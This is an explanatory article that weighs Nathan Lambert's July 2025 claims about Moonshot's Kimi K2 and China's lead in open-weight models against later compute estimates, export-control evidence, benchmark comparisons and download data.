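# Nathan Lambert on Kimi K2 and China's Lead in Open-Weight AI Models

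## What Lambert argued in July 2025

Nathan Lambert is a machine-learning researcher in Seattle who writes Interconnects, a newsletter about how companies and laboratories build language models. On 14 July 2025 he published a short post there, *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal*. Three days earlier Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup, had released Kimi K2, a model that anyone could download. Lambert took the release as a sign that strong open models from China had become routine and that the West was falling further behind in building them. He wanted American laboratories and funders to respond.

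"Open" covers several degrees of access to a language model. A model's weights, or parameters, are billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and determine the text it produces. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers, so anyone with enough hardware can run and adapt it. A closed model, such as the main models of OpenAI and Anthropic, stays on its developer's machines, and users can reach it only through an app or a paid interface. Few developers release fully open models, which also come with their training data, code and records so that outsiders can study or repeat the training. The programmer Simon Willison singles out Olmo, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), because its releases include all of this and most open-weight releases do not. DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory in Lambert's title, publishes weights but withholds its data and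 important parts of its process. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, a participant cited the European Open Source AI Index's verdict that DeepSeek's models are "at best" open weights.

Lambert had a stake in the funding he called for. In July 2025 he worked at Ai2, a nonprofit, on the later stages of training Olmo, so he knew from practice what training open models involves. He had joined in October 2023 from Hugging Face, the main website for distributing such models. Ten days before the K2 post, he had proposed an "American DeepSeek Project". When he left Ai2 in June 2026, he wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that his aims included a "vibrant and diverse open (model) ecosystem", which he values as a check on the concentration of power in a few AI companies. Readers can check his factual claims about K2 against public documents, but his case for funding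 deserves a more wary reading because his employer was an obvious candidate for the money.

### The first DeepSeek moment

DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese investment firm High-Flyer, released a general-purpose model, V3, in December 2024 and a reasoning model, R1, the following month. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers, which helps most in mathematics and programming. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, reports that R1 reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1, until then the best-known reasoning model, at a much lower training cost. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI training, lost half a trillion dollars in market value on 27 January 2025 as investors reacted. *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* (Lyons, 2025) says that a small table of training costs in DeepSeek's V3 paper played a key part in the panic. Lambert uses "DeepSeek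 moment" to mean a Chinese release that forces Western observers to change their expectations in this way.

Lambert discusses two gaps that are easy to confuse. The Chinese-American open gap is between the best Chinese and the best American open-weight models. The open-closed gap is between the best open-weight models from any country and the best closed ones. In mid-2025 the strongest closed models were American and the strongest open ones Chinese, so a Chinese open model that gained on OpenAI's models narrowed the open-closed gap. If American open models did not improve in the meantime, it also widened the Chinese-American open gap. Lambert claimed that the open-closed gap was narrowing and the Chinese-American open gap was widening, and these claims need separate evidence.

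### The model

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025), appeared on 28 July 2025, two weeks after the post. It describes a mixture-of-experts model with about 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at any time. Most layers of such a model contain many separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). K2 has 384 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, plus one shared expert that handles every token. All the parameters must sit in memory, so K2 cannot run on an ordinary computer. The model uses only the active parameters to process each token, so their number largely determines how much computation is needed.

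Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and reference material, then trained it further to carry out multi-step tasks with outside tools, which the company calls agentic work. For this second stage, Bai and colleagues gathered more than 3,000 real software tools, generated over 20,000 synthetic ones, and had simulated users set tasks for simulated agents. They kept only the runs that met written criteria for success. They also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that pass a check, such as code that runs correctly.

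K2 does not write out long reasoning before it answers. On its product site, Kimi, Moonshot called it a "reflex-grade model without long thinking" and offered two downloads, a base model for developers who want to do further training and a finished version for chat and agents. K2 uses the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software, with one added clause that affects almost no users. The clause, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to prominently display the name "Kimi K2". Lambert found the clause "somewhat annoying" but easy to comply with, and noted that it conflicts with strict open-source principles.

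### The argument in order

In his opening summary, Lambert claimed that High-Flyer, the organisation behind DeepSeek, is far from China's only capable AI laboratory. He also claimed that China is approaching or has reached the absolute frontier of model performance, and that the West is falling even further behind on open models.

These claims need different amounts of proof. One good counterexample is enough to show that DeepSeek is not unique, and K2 was one. The claim about the frontier is harder to prove, and Lambert hedged it with "or reached". Moonshot's own tests could not have settled it, because they compared K2 only with models running in non-reasoning modes, while the strongest closed systems of July 2025 were reasoning models. Showing that the West was falling *further* behind requires measurements from at least two dates, but Lambert offered a ranking from a single date and his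 knowledge of the field.

He concluded that controlling who can train leading models is extremely difficult, because excellent models are likely wherever talent and enough computing power come together. He expected the number of capable organisations to keep growing. He also argued that developers were training better models without substantially more computing power, so chip restrictions would slow Chinese companies but could not simply stop them.

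Lambert also expanded on the West's lag in open models. He thought the best American open model was "maybe, Llama-4-Maverick?", from Meta, and that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Qwen (Alibaba's model group) had all released more useful models on more permissive terms. Tencent, MiniMax and Z.ai were slightly behind those three. A reader commented that a different American open model was the best, but it was also built on Llama, so Lambert's argument still holds. He added that new products that use models heavily stood to gain from open weights, because hosting companies can offer these models at lower margins than closed labs charge.

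Lambert did not expect K2 to repeat January's shock. R1 had drawn a huge audience from outside the technical community because it was the first model to show users its reasoning, and K2 had no such novelty. The public was also already used to the idea that a final training run can be cheap, so another low figure would surprise fewer people. K2 would have to spread through developers instead. Lambert saw early signs of this, as people were plugging K2 into Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it had overtaken xAI's new Grok 4 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

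Lambert also discussed OpenAI's delay of its open-weight model, which it had planned to launch the week after K2's release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the delay on the day K2 came out. He said the model needed further safety tests and that weights can't be recalled once they are released. Many people attributed the delay to K2. Lambert reported that someone at OpenAI had told him this was very likely untrue, but he still wrote that "this is what being on the back foot looks like". This is the weakest part of the post, because a rumour that Lambert himself thought false is not evidence that K2 influenced OpenAI's decision. At most, it shows how ready people were by then to believe that a Chinese startup could have that influence.

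Lambert ended by calling on the leaders of closed American laboratories to rethink the long-term contest over whose models researchers and developers adopt. He also wanted funding for "great, open science projects in the U.S. and Europe". Without these, he wrote, the West was losing its place as the foundation of AI research.

### Better models from the same computing power

The claim about computing power is the one that a reader can test with arithmetic. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations in a training run at

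training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each training token. The forward pass through the network uses one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass, which computes the corrections, uses about four more operations. For K2, the rule gives 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3.0 × 10^24 operations. For DeepSeek V3, it gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24, using figures from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

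| | DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | Kimi K2 (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 32 billion |
| Experts per layer (chosen per token) | 256 (8) | 384 (8) |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.5 trillion |
| Chips | Nvidia H800 | Nvidia H800 |
| Estimated training compute | 3.3 × 10^24 operations | 3.0 × 10^24 operations |

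The difference between K2 and V3 under the simple rule is too small to matter. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a more detailed formula and estimates 2.9 × 10^24 operations for V3, which differs from the simple rule's estimate for V3 by more than that rule's estimates for the two models differ from each other. K2 used about the same amount of training compute as V3 and scored higher on most published tests, so Chinese developers had learned to use compute more efficiently in the seven months between the two models.

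Bai and colleagues explain where some of the gain came from. In small trial runs, they kept the number of active parameters fixed and added more experts to choose from, and the model learned more from the same amount of compute. K2 has 48 experts for each active one. At V3's ratio of 32, reaching the same level of error took 1.15 times as much compute. They also replaced AdamW, the usual algorithm for updating weights, with Muon, which lets a model learn more from each token, and added a correction to stop the instability that Muon causes in large models. Finally, they had a language model reword valuable texts. An early version of K2 trained once on each of ten rewordings answered 28.9% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 23.8% after ten passes over the original text.

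However, the rule counts only the main training run. DeepSeek used 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip-hours on the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. Moonshot put a great deal of work into that stage, and the 3.0 × 10^24 figure leaves out the computing it required. That work probably explains some of K2's lead in programming. But K2's base model, which had not gone through that stage, also beat V3's on most of Moonshot's tests, so the efficiency gain in the main run is real.

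### What this says about export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the first version of the rules. As Lambert explained in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, written soon after V3 came out, the chip calculates as fast as the H100 sold elsewhere but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, and DeepSeek wrote its own communication software to make up for that. By July 2025, two Chinese laboratories had trained strong models on such chips. The controls had not kept China out of the front rank altogether, and Lambert was right to say that they are "not a binary on/off bottleneck".

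K2 cannot show how much the chip controls slow China, because the comparison is between Chinese laboratories under the same controls. Measuring the effect would require knowing what Moonshot would have built if it could have bought as many chips as it wanted. A training budget that stays flat from one leading model to the next is also what a binding chip shortage would produce. The efficiency gains do not cancel the shortage either, because Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their methods, and an American laboratory can apply them on much more hardware.

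Two months before K2's release, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year, while the United States would keep far more and better chips. It argued that the American advantage lay in total computing capacity. On that view, China can produce a strong model even when export controls are effective.

Later evidence fits this picture better than the idea that chips no longer matter. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. In July 2026, after visiting Moonshot, Lambert described a "GPU-limited environment", meaning one short of AI chips, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. He had joked to Moonshot's researchers that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100-class machines, and they were shocked. He thought Chinese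 laboratories had far less computing power than American ones but could devote a larger share of it to training because, until recently, they had fewer customers to serve. He was also hearing that some of them got around the export controls. If so, their results are weaker evidence of what the permitted chips can do.

The size of the shortage became clearer in November 2026, when Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, published *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They counted cooling units in satellite images of Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia to infer its power capacity, and from that estimated that it holds the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. That makes Horinger one of the largest AI data centres in China, with about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest,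 SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia to the export controls. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's total chip output provides roughly one twenty-fifth of the computing power of Nvidia's.

Neither comparison measures the two countries' total computing power, and Chinese laboratories also use Nvidia chips, as they did for K2 and V3. Still, the Horinger estimate helps explain how Lambert's observation and the shortage can both be true. DeepSeek trained V3 in under two months on 2,048 H800s, and Horinger has, on paper, about forty times that capacity. A run the size of K2's would not have exhausted China's supply. The controls limit runs many times larger, the experiments that precede a run, and the serving of a model to millions of users, and comparing two modest runs does not measure these effects.

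### The five-million-dollar figure

Lambert wrote that the public already knew leading models were cheap to train, pointing to the "$5M training cost number" for V3. The figure comes from the table that had alarmed investors in January. DeepSeek calculated a cost of $5.576 million by multiplying the 2.788 million H800 hours used for the whole run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Directly below the table, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this excludes earlier research and all trial experiments.

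Three weeks after the K2 post, on 4 August 2025, Lambert launched a campaign for American open models with Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*. There he called the same $5 million "misleading on what it actually takes to develop these models". This was consistent with his earlier post on V3's cost, where he had guessed that DeepSeek's preparatory experiments used two to four times the computing power of the reported run, and that a year of the company's operations, including its chips and its 139 technical authors, cost nearer $500 million. The K2 post includes a shorter version of this qualification, that the final training run is cheap "once the technical expertise is built up".

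But he overestimated how much the public had understood. Most people concluded in January that a leading model costs $5 million, the error he had been correcting.

He also expected Moonshot's report to contain a similarly low number. Its sections on hardware and training method don't give the total chip-hours. If Moonshot's chips worked at the same rate as DeepSeek's did for V3, K2's main run would have taken about 2.5 million chip-hours and cost $5 million at the same rental price. The true figure is probably higher, because DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format, which Moonshot avoided because it feared harming quality. Lambert says that format can at most double a chip's effective speed, so K2's run would have cost less than $10 million.

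The cost of becoming able to attempt such a run is relevant to his claim that nobody can easily control who trains leading models. In August he put the minimum at a cluster of more than 10,000 leading chips. At $30,000 each, the price he had used for V3, the chips alone would cost more than $300 million, before electricity, salaries or failed experiments. Several Chinese companies and many American and European ones could raise that much, but a university or a small nonprofit could not. Ai2's researchers were in that position when Lambert asked for outside money.

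## What benchmark tests show about Chinese and American models

In his Interconnects post, Lambert called K2 the best open model available "by a clear margin", but he gave no scores. According to Moonshot's technical report, K2 scored 65.8% on SWE-Bench Verified, 75.1% on GPQA-Diamond and 49.5% on AIME 2025. SWE-Bench Verified measures whether a model can fix reported bugs in real software projects, using each project's tests to check the fix. GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts answer correctly and most other people get wrong. AIME is a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students.

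Moonshot's comparison left out reasoning models, an important omission for the science questions. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later measured 81.3% on GPQA for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1, which was six weeks old when K2 came out. The same version scored only 44.6% on SWE-Bench Verified. So Lambert's claim of a "clear margin" was right for programming, K2's speciality, but wrong for hard science questions.

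Scores from different testers may not be directly comparable, especially in programming. CAISI gave Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version that Moonshot released in November 2025, 56.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, almost ten points below Moonshot's own figure for the older K2. The gap probably reflects differences in testing rather than a decline in the model. CAISI's scores on this test tend to be lower than other testers', which it attributes to differences in instructions, the software around the model and how much text the model is allowed to produce.

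Lambert also wrote that China was approaching "(or reached)" the frontier. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a fairer test of this because it includes reasoning models. Epoch AI calculates it by combining many benchmarks into one score. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which came out two weeks after K2, scores 145.8, and OpenAI's closed o3, from April 2025, scores 147.3. Their uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely, so "approaching" was fair, and "reached" was at least arguable until 7 August, when OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores 150.0.

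### The Chinese-American open gap

China led in open models before K2. On Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, the top Chinese open-weight model overtook the top American one in December 2024, the month DeepSeek released V3. The first serious American response was the delayed OpenAI model that Lambert discussed, which came out as gpt-oss on 5 August 2025. CAISI later compared it with K2 Thinking.

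| Test (percentage correct) | gpt-oss (American, open) | Kimi K2 Thinking (Chinese, open) | GPT-5 (American, closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 42.6 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.2 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 85.5 | 89.3 | 89.8 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 77.7 | 83.2 | 87.7 |
| SMT 2025 (contest mathematics) | 82.3 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
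| OTIS-AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 72.9 | 84.3 | 91.9 |
| CVE-Bench (cyberattack) | 42.2 | 50.5 | 65.6 |
| Cybench (cyberattack) | 49.5 | 40.0 | 73.5 |

K2 Thinking scored higher than gpt-oss on every benchmark in the comparison except Cybench, but it was three months newer and has roughly nine times as many parameters as the larger gpt-oss model. Qwen3-235B-Thinking is a fairer comparison. It came out eleven days before gpt-oss, and Epoch estimates that the two used almost the same training compute (4.8 and 4.9 × 10^24 operations). Qwen still leads by five points on the ECI. OpenAI had therefore improved on Llama but had not caught up with the Chinese models, and a shortage of computing power does not explain why.

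By late 2026 there were more American open-weight models. Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較* ("Comparison of open-weight models"), a Japanese-language copy of its leaderboard from 22 November, ranks Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 46 points. Tencent's Hy4 follows with 35, then DeepSeek with 33 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with 32. The best American model, Inkling 2 Small from the startup Thinking Machines, has 31. Without Moonshot, the Chinese lead would have been four points instead of 15.

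Amazon released a stronger American model, Ergo, on 1 December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago a closed model had first reached the score of each country's best open model. On 3 December the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Ergo, which puts the American model about three months behind the Chinese one.

Lambert was right about who led, but his claim that this gap was "only increasing in magnitude" has so far been wrong. In August 2025 the gap was five ECI points, or about two and a half months at Epoch's recent rate of about two points a month. That is close to the December 2026 figure. The two figures come from different indexes, so comparing them can rule out only a large change, but sixteen months of continued growth should have been visible.

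When Amazon (2026) tested several models on software tasks drawn from its own businesses and kept out of training, Ergo even beat Kimi K3.1 Pro, solving 65.4% of the tasks compared with 58.6%. Amazon knows its own kind of work better than Moonshot does, so this is weak evidence about the general ranking, but it is good evidence that the order of the top two models now depends on the task, unlike the order of Llama 4 and K2.

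### The open-closed gap

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones range from two to ten months. Epoch finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, or eight ECI points, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier average was three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months, using data from METR, an evaluation group. METR measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. By Mozilla's figures, this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lead means they can complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can.

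CAISI estimates a longer lag. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the next Chinese leader level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Yet the two Chinese models score nearly the same on the software, science and mathematics tests that CAISI reports for both, and GLM-5.2 leads by more than three points only on a cyber test. A two-month difference between estimates matters little, because closed models improve in jumps and a small difference in an open model's score can change which release it matches, shifting its estimated lag by months.

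The choice of tests makes a bigger difference. A comparison across 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026 measured how long open models took to match closed models' scores. The lag was roughly 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Some of the extra lag on private tests may arise because testers, to protect the questions, often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. CAISI avoids this problem by running the models on its own servers.

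CAISI's own private test shows how hard the public-private difference is to read. PortBench asks a model to rewrite a program in another language and checks the result against hidden tests. GPT-5.5 beat GLM-5.2 by 6 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 36 on PortBench. Raw points mislead here, because models bunch together near the top of an easy test. Odds, the success rate divided by the failure rate, allow for that:

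| | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% (1.4 times GLM-5.2's odds) | 78.0% (5.0 times) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% (2.2 times) | 60.7% (2.2 times) |

GLM-5.2 does much worse against GPT-5.5 on the private test than on the public one, but its performance relative to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 is exactly the same on both tests. If GLM-5.2's public score were simply inflated, it should have lost ground to both models on the private test.

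Old tests can also become too easy. Every model CAISI tested, Chinese or American, scored 95% or more on its three mathematics contests, so these can no longer show a large gap between models. SemiAnalysis dealt with this in an August 2026 comparison by choosing separate benchmarks for each era of models.

The gap also varies by skill, and in July 2026 it was wide for cyberattacks. UK AISI and CAISI (2026), the British and American government testers, examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in the week after its release. They gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never used a flaw to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the leading closed models did so with 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. K3 finished the whole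 attack once in ten attempts, which only four publicly released closed models had done before. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so the difference would have been smaller for ordinary customers.

Raschka's figures are the most recent and the most favourable to open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, whether or not a new closed model is released. A figure taken at release is therefore the lowest a model will have, and an average such as Epoch's will be higher. Raschka's other figures at release are 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo. The figures don't form a steady trend. For example, Llama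 3.1, an American model, was closer to the frontier in mid-2024 than R1 was the following January.

All these methods measure the age of the closed model that today's best open model matches. They don't show how long open developers will need to match today's best closed model. On 3 December that was Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 points on the index Raschka used, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

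### Have DeepSeek moments become normal?

Readers can check the claim in Lambert's title against release dates. The table lists leading Chinese open-weight releases from K2 onwards. The date for Kimi K3.1 Pro is the day its weights became public.

| Date | Model | Developer | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot | Best open model for programming |
| 25 July 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Alibaba | 145.8 on the ECI |
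| 6 November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | Most capable Chinese model, according to CAISI |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 146.5 on the ECI, just above K2 Thinking |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 148.2 on the ECI |
| 11 February 2026 | GLM-5 | Z.ai | 146.6 on the ECI |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 151.6 on the ECI |
| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Close behind K2.6 |
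| 16 June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Probably the most capable open model, according to CAISI |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Well ahead of GLM-5.2 on cyber tests |
| 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | First among open models, according to Raschka |

The four developers together averaged a strong release about every seven weeks, and the list is not complete. In late April 2026, *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) showed a model from the phone maker Xiaomi tied with Kimi K2.6 at the top of its open ranking. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture at Harvard in October, includes a timeline of key open-weight models whose four entries for 2026 are all Chinese.

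Strong Chinese releases did become normal, as Lambert predicted. It is less clear that each was a DeepSeek moment, because releases that arrive every seven weeks soon stop surprising people, and most of the models in the table raised the best open-model score by a few points. Kimi K3 has the best claim to being a DeepSeek moment, since it made Lambert change his estimate.

### Lambert's changing estimates

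In *5 Thoughts on Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in Interconnects in November 2025, Lambert said that, if forced to choose, he would put the gap between open and closed models at "4-6+ months". His estimate included models that American companies had finished but not yet released. Chinese labs release models sooner after training, which makes them look closer to American labs than they are, and Anthropic in particular can hold a model for months. Epoch and Raschka compare only public models, so their figures should be lower than his.

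By February 2026 Lambert was more sceptical than in July 2025, when he had described China as "continuing to approach" the frontier. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) wrote that a new open model sets off talk of a closing gap every few months, and that he always finds the story "overblown". He thought the gap was holding at about six months and would most likely stay between six and nine. He was surprised that it had not grown, given how much more the American companies could spend on computing, data and research.

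In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert predicted that closed laboratories would "clearly draw ahead" because they can train on what happens when paying customers use their agents for real work. He also expected Chinese laboratories to run into funding trouble, perhaps before the end of 2026, and their models to weaken three to nine months later.

After Kimi K3 came out, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the gap had shrunk from a debated 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5, and that K3 should raise most people's estimate of the chance that China takes the overall lead. He didn't specify whether he meant the gap between open and closed models or the gap between the two countries' best models of any kind. Raschka's figure of 95 days for K3 is at the bottom of Lambert's range, and K3.1 Pro's 64 days at release is below it. The cyber results suggest a longer lag.

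Lambert's estimates and the measured lags have both moved with the latest big release. The prediction that closed laboratories will draw ahead has not come true on general indexes as of December 2026. The funding trouble he described would not show up in scores until well into 2027, so it is too early to judge that part of the prediction.

### Distillation and tuning to benchmarks

Chinese models may also score well because their developers train them on the outputs of stronger models, which is called distillation, or tune them to the kinds of questions used in well-known benchmarks. If Chinese laboratories mostly rely on these methods, their models' closeness to American ones in the rankings would not show that the laboratories could have reached that level on their own, or that the models are as useful as their scores suggest.

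Lambert accepts part of this. In February 2026 he thought constant distillation from closed models probably explained "a large portion" of the catch-up, though he expected it to matter less as developers relied more on reinforcement learning. He also reported many complaints that Alibaba had tuned its latest Qwen model to benchmarks. In his mid-2026 bets he wrote that Chinese labs focus slightly more than American labs on benchmark scores, because investors and users judge them by whether they keep up. He added that closed models tend to be more robust than open models with similar scores.

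Lambert was firmer about Kimi K3, arguing that distillation had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree" because the model was too good and Moonshot had visibly solved the same engineering problems as OpenAI and Anthropic. The second reason is stronger than the first. A distilled model can be very good, and Lambert says in the same post that a student model can outperform its teacher. But Moonshot's changes to K3's architecture must be its own work or come from published research, since a closed model's answers don't reveal how its developer built it. Moonshot says K3 has about 2.5 times the training efficiency of K2. That figure doesn't show how much of K3 came from other companies' models, because it also covers "refined training and data recipes", and the data could include distilled text.

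Tuning to benchmarks is the easier charge to test, because a tuned model should do worse on tasks its developer has never seen. Amazon's results allow a rough check. On DeepSWE, a public programming benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3%. On Amazon's held-out tasks, Kimi fell to 58.6% while Opus 5.5 rose to 85.3%. Two American models showed a similar pattern, so Kimi's drop is weaker evidence of tuning than it would be alone. Amazon's Ergo also beat Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE but finished 20 points behind it on the held-out tasks, and Meta's Muse Spark Open fell from 56.6% to 28.1%, a larger drop than that of any Chinese model in the comparison. Open models in general share this weakness, whichever country they come from, which agrees with Lambert's remark about robustness.

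Some results suggest a smaller effect specific to Chinese models. Inkling 2 Small was two points behind GLM-5.3 on DeepSWE but seven points ahead of it on Amazon's tasks. Z.ai placed the earlier GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in programming, whereas CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. GLM-5.2 got full marks in mathematics only when CAISI used Z.ai's recommended wording, and its scores were 5–10% lower without it. These results are all for Z.ai's models, and Moonshot's may differ.

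Held-out tests can't show how much of Chinese models' ability comes from distillation, because a model that learns from a better one can gain real ability that carries over to new tasks. Training records would show this, but Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish weights without them. The next best evidence would come if American companies managed to cut off Chinese developers' access to their models. If distillation had been the main source of Chinese progress, new Chinese releases should then start to fall further behind within a generation or two. Lambert has bet that a cutoff would not decide the balance between Chinese and American models.

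## What downloads and usage data show

In his July 2025 post, Lambert warned that the West was losing its place as the foundation of AI research. That place depends on which models researchers and developers build on. Nobody can count this use directly, because anyone with a model's weights can run it without telling its maker. Analysts instead estimate it from downloads, derivative models and traffic through online marketplaces.

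### What the measures capture and miss

Hugging Face records a download whenever a person or a program requests a model's files. Much of this traffic is automatic. For example, automated tests for vLLM, a program for running models, keep fetching a small, old Meta model that hardly anyone uses (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, *Economies of Open Intelligence*, 2025). Downloads also miss much real use, because a company can download a model once, copy it to its own servers and serve millions of customers. Hugging Face's figures also leave out downloads from ModelScope, Alibaba's own site, where users in China can get the same models. In *8 plots that explain the state of open models* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert called downloads "a very noisy metric" but the best one available.

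Derivatives are closer to serious use, because adapting a model takes some effort. Developers who upload an adapted model to Hugging Face can tag the model they started from, and analysts count the tags. This count misses private adaptations. For example, the maker of the programming tool Cursor built its Composer model on a large Chinese mixture-of-experts model, according to Interconnects, and a product like that wouldn't be counted if the developer didn't release the weights. The total also depends on how derivatives are defined. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 derivatives for its Qwen models in August 2026, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Hugging Face counted 151,448 in its own report that month, which Constellation Research (2026) quotes.

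OpenRouter publishes the number of tokens each model processes, which measures actual use, but only on its own marketplace. The data exclude, for example, a bank that buys directly from OpenAI or runs Qwen on its own machines. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's figures but decided against it because its users and selection of models are limited and the data favour models that have no paid interface elsewhere.

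### The crossover in summer 2025

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), published in April and revised in May, combined all three measures. Lambert and Florian Brand, who works with him at Interconnects, tracked about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT and assigned each to a region by its developer's headquarters. By their count, Chinese models passed American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025, about two weeks after the K2 post.

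| Cumulative downloads | March 2025 | March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |

Downloads of American models quadrupled in a year, so developers did not abandon these models. But Chinese models grew much faster, adding over a billion downloads while American models added about 550 million.

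The other measures moved the same way. China's share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. On OpenRouter, its share of open-model tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. The OpenRouter shares cover only the ten most-used open models each month, so they can change sharply. Meta's share fell from 37.4% to zero between January and August 2025, but zero means only that no Llama model was left in the top ten. Xiaomi's share rose from zero to 27.2% within about a month of releasing one model.

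A share of open-model tokens also leaves out the use of closed models. In mid-January 2026, Chinese models handled only about a fifth of the tokens that American companies sent through OpenRouter, judging by figures from the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. By July the share had tripled to about 58%. These figures are better evidence for Lambert's worry than the 72.7%, because they cover American companies that could have chosen American models.

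Lambert and Brand are not neutral, since their report grew out of data that Lambert gathered for his campaign for American open models. They also chose which models to track, and left out embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search and sorting. That choice is defensible, since these models are a poor guide to the frontier, but it favours China because American developers have long been strong in this area.

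Longpre and colleagues instead counted every kind of model, including those for images and speech, allowed one download per user per day, and ignored models more than a year old. They attribute 17.1% of downloads from August 2024 to August 2025 to China and 15.8% to the United States. Most of the rest went to models uploaded by individuals and online communities, many of whom repackage other developers' work. China's 1.3-point lead seems small next to the ATOM Report's lead of 428 million downloads, partly because the dates differ. Lambert and Brand also had China only 23 million downloads ahead at the start of August 2025.

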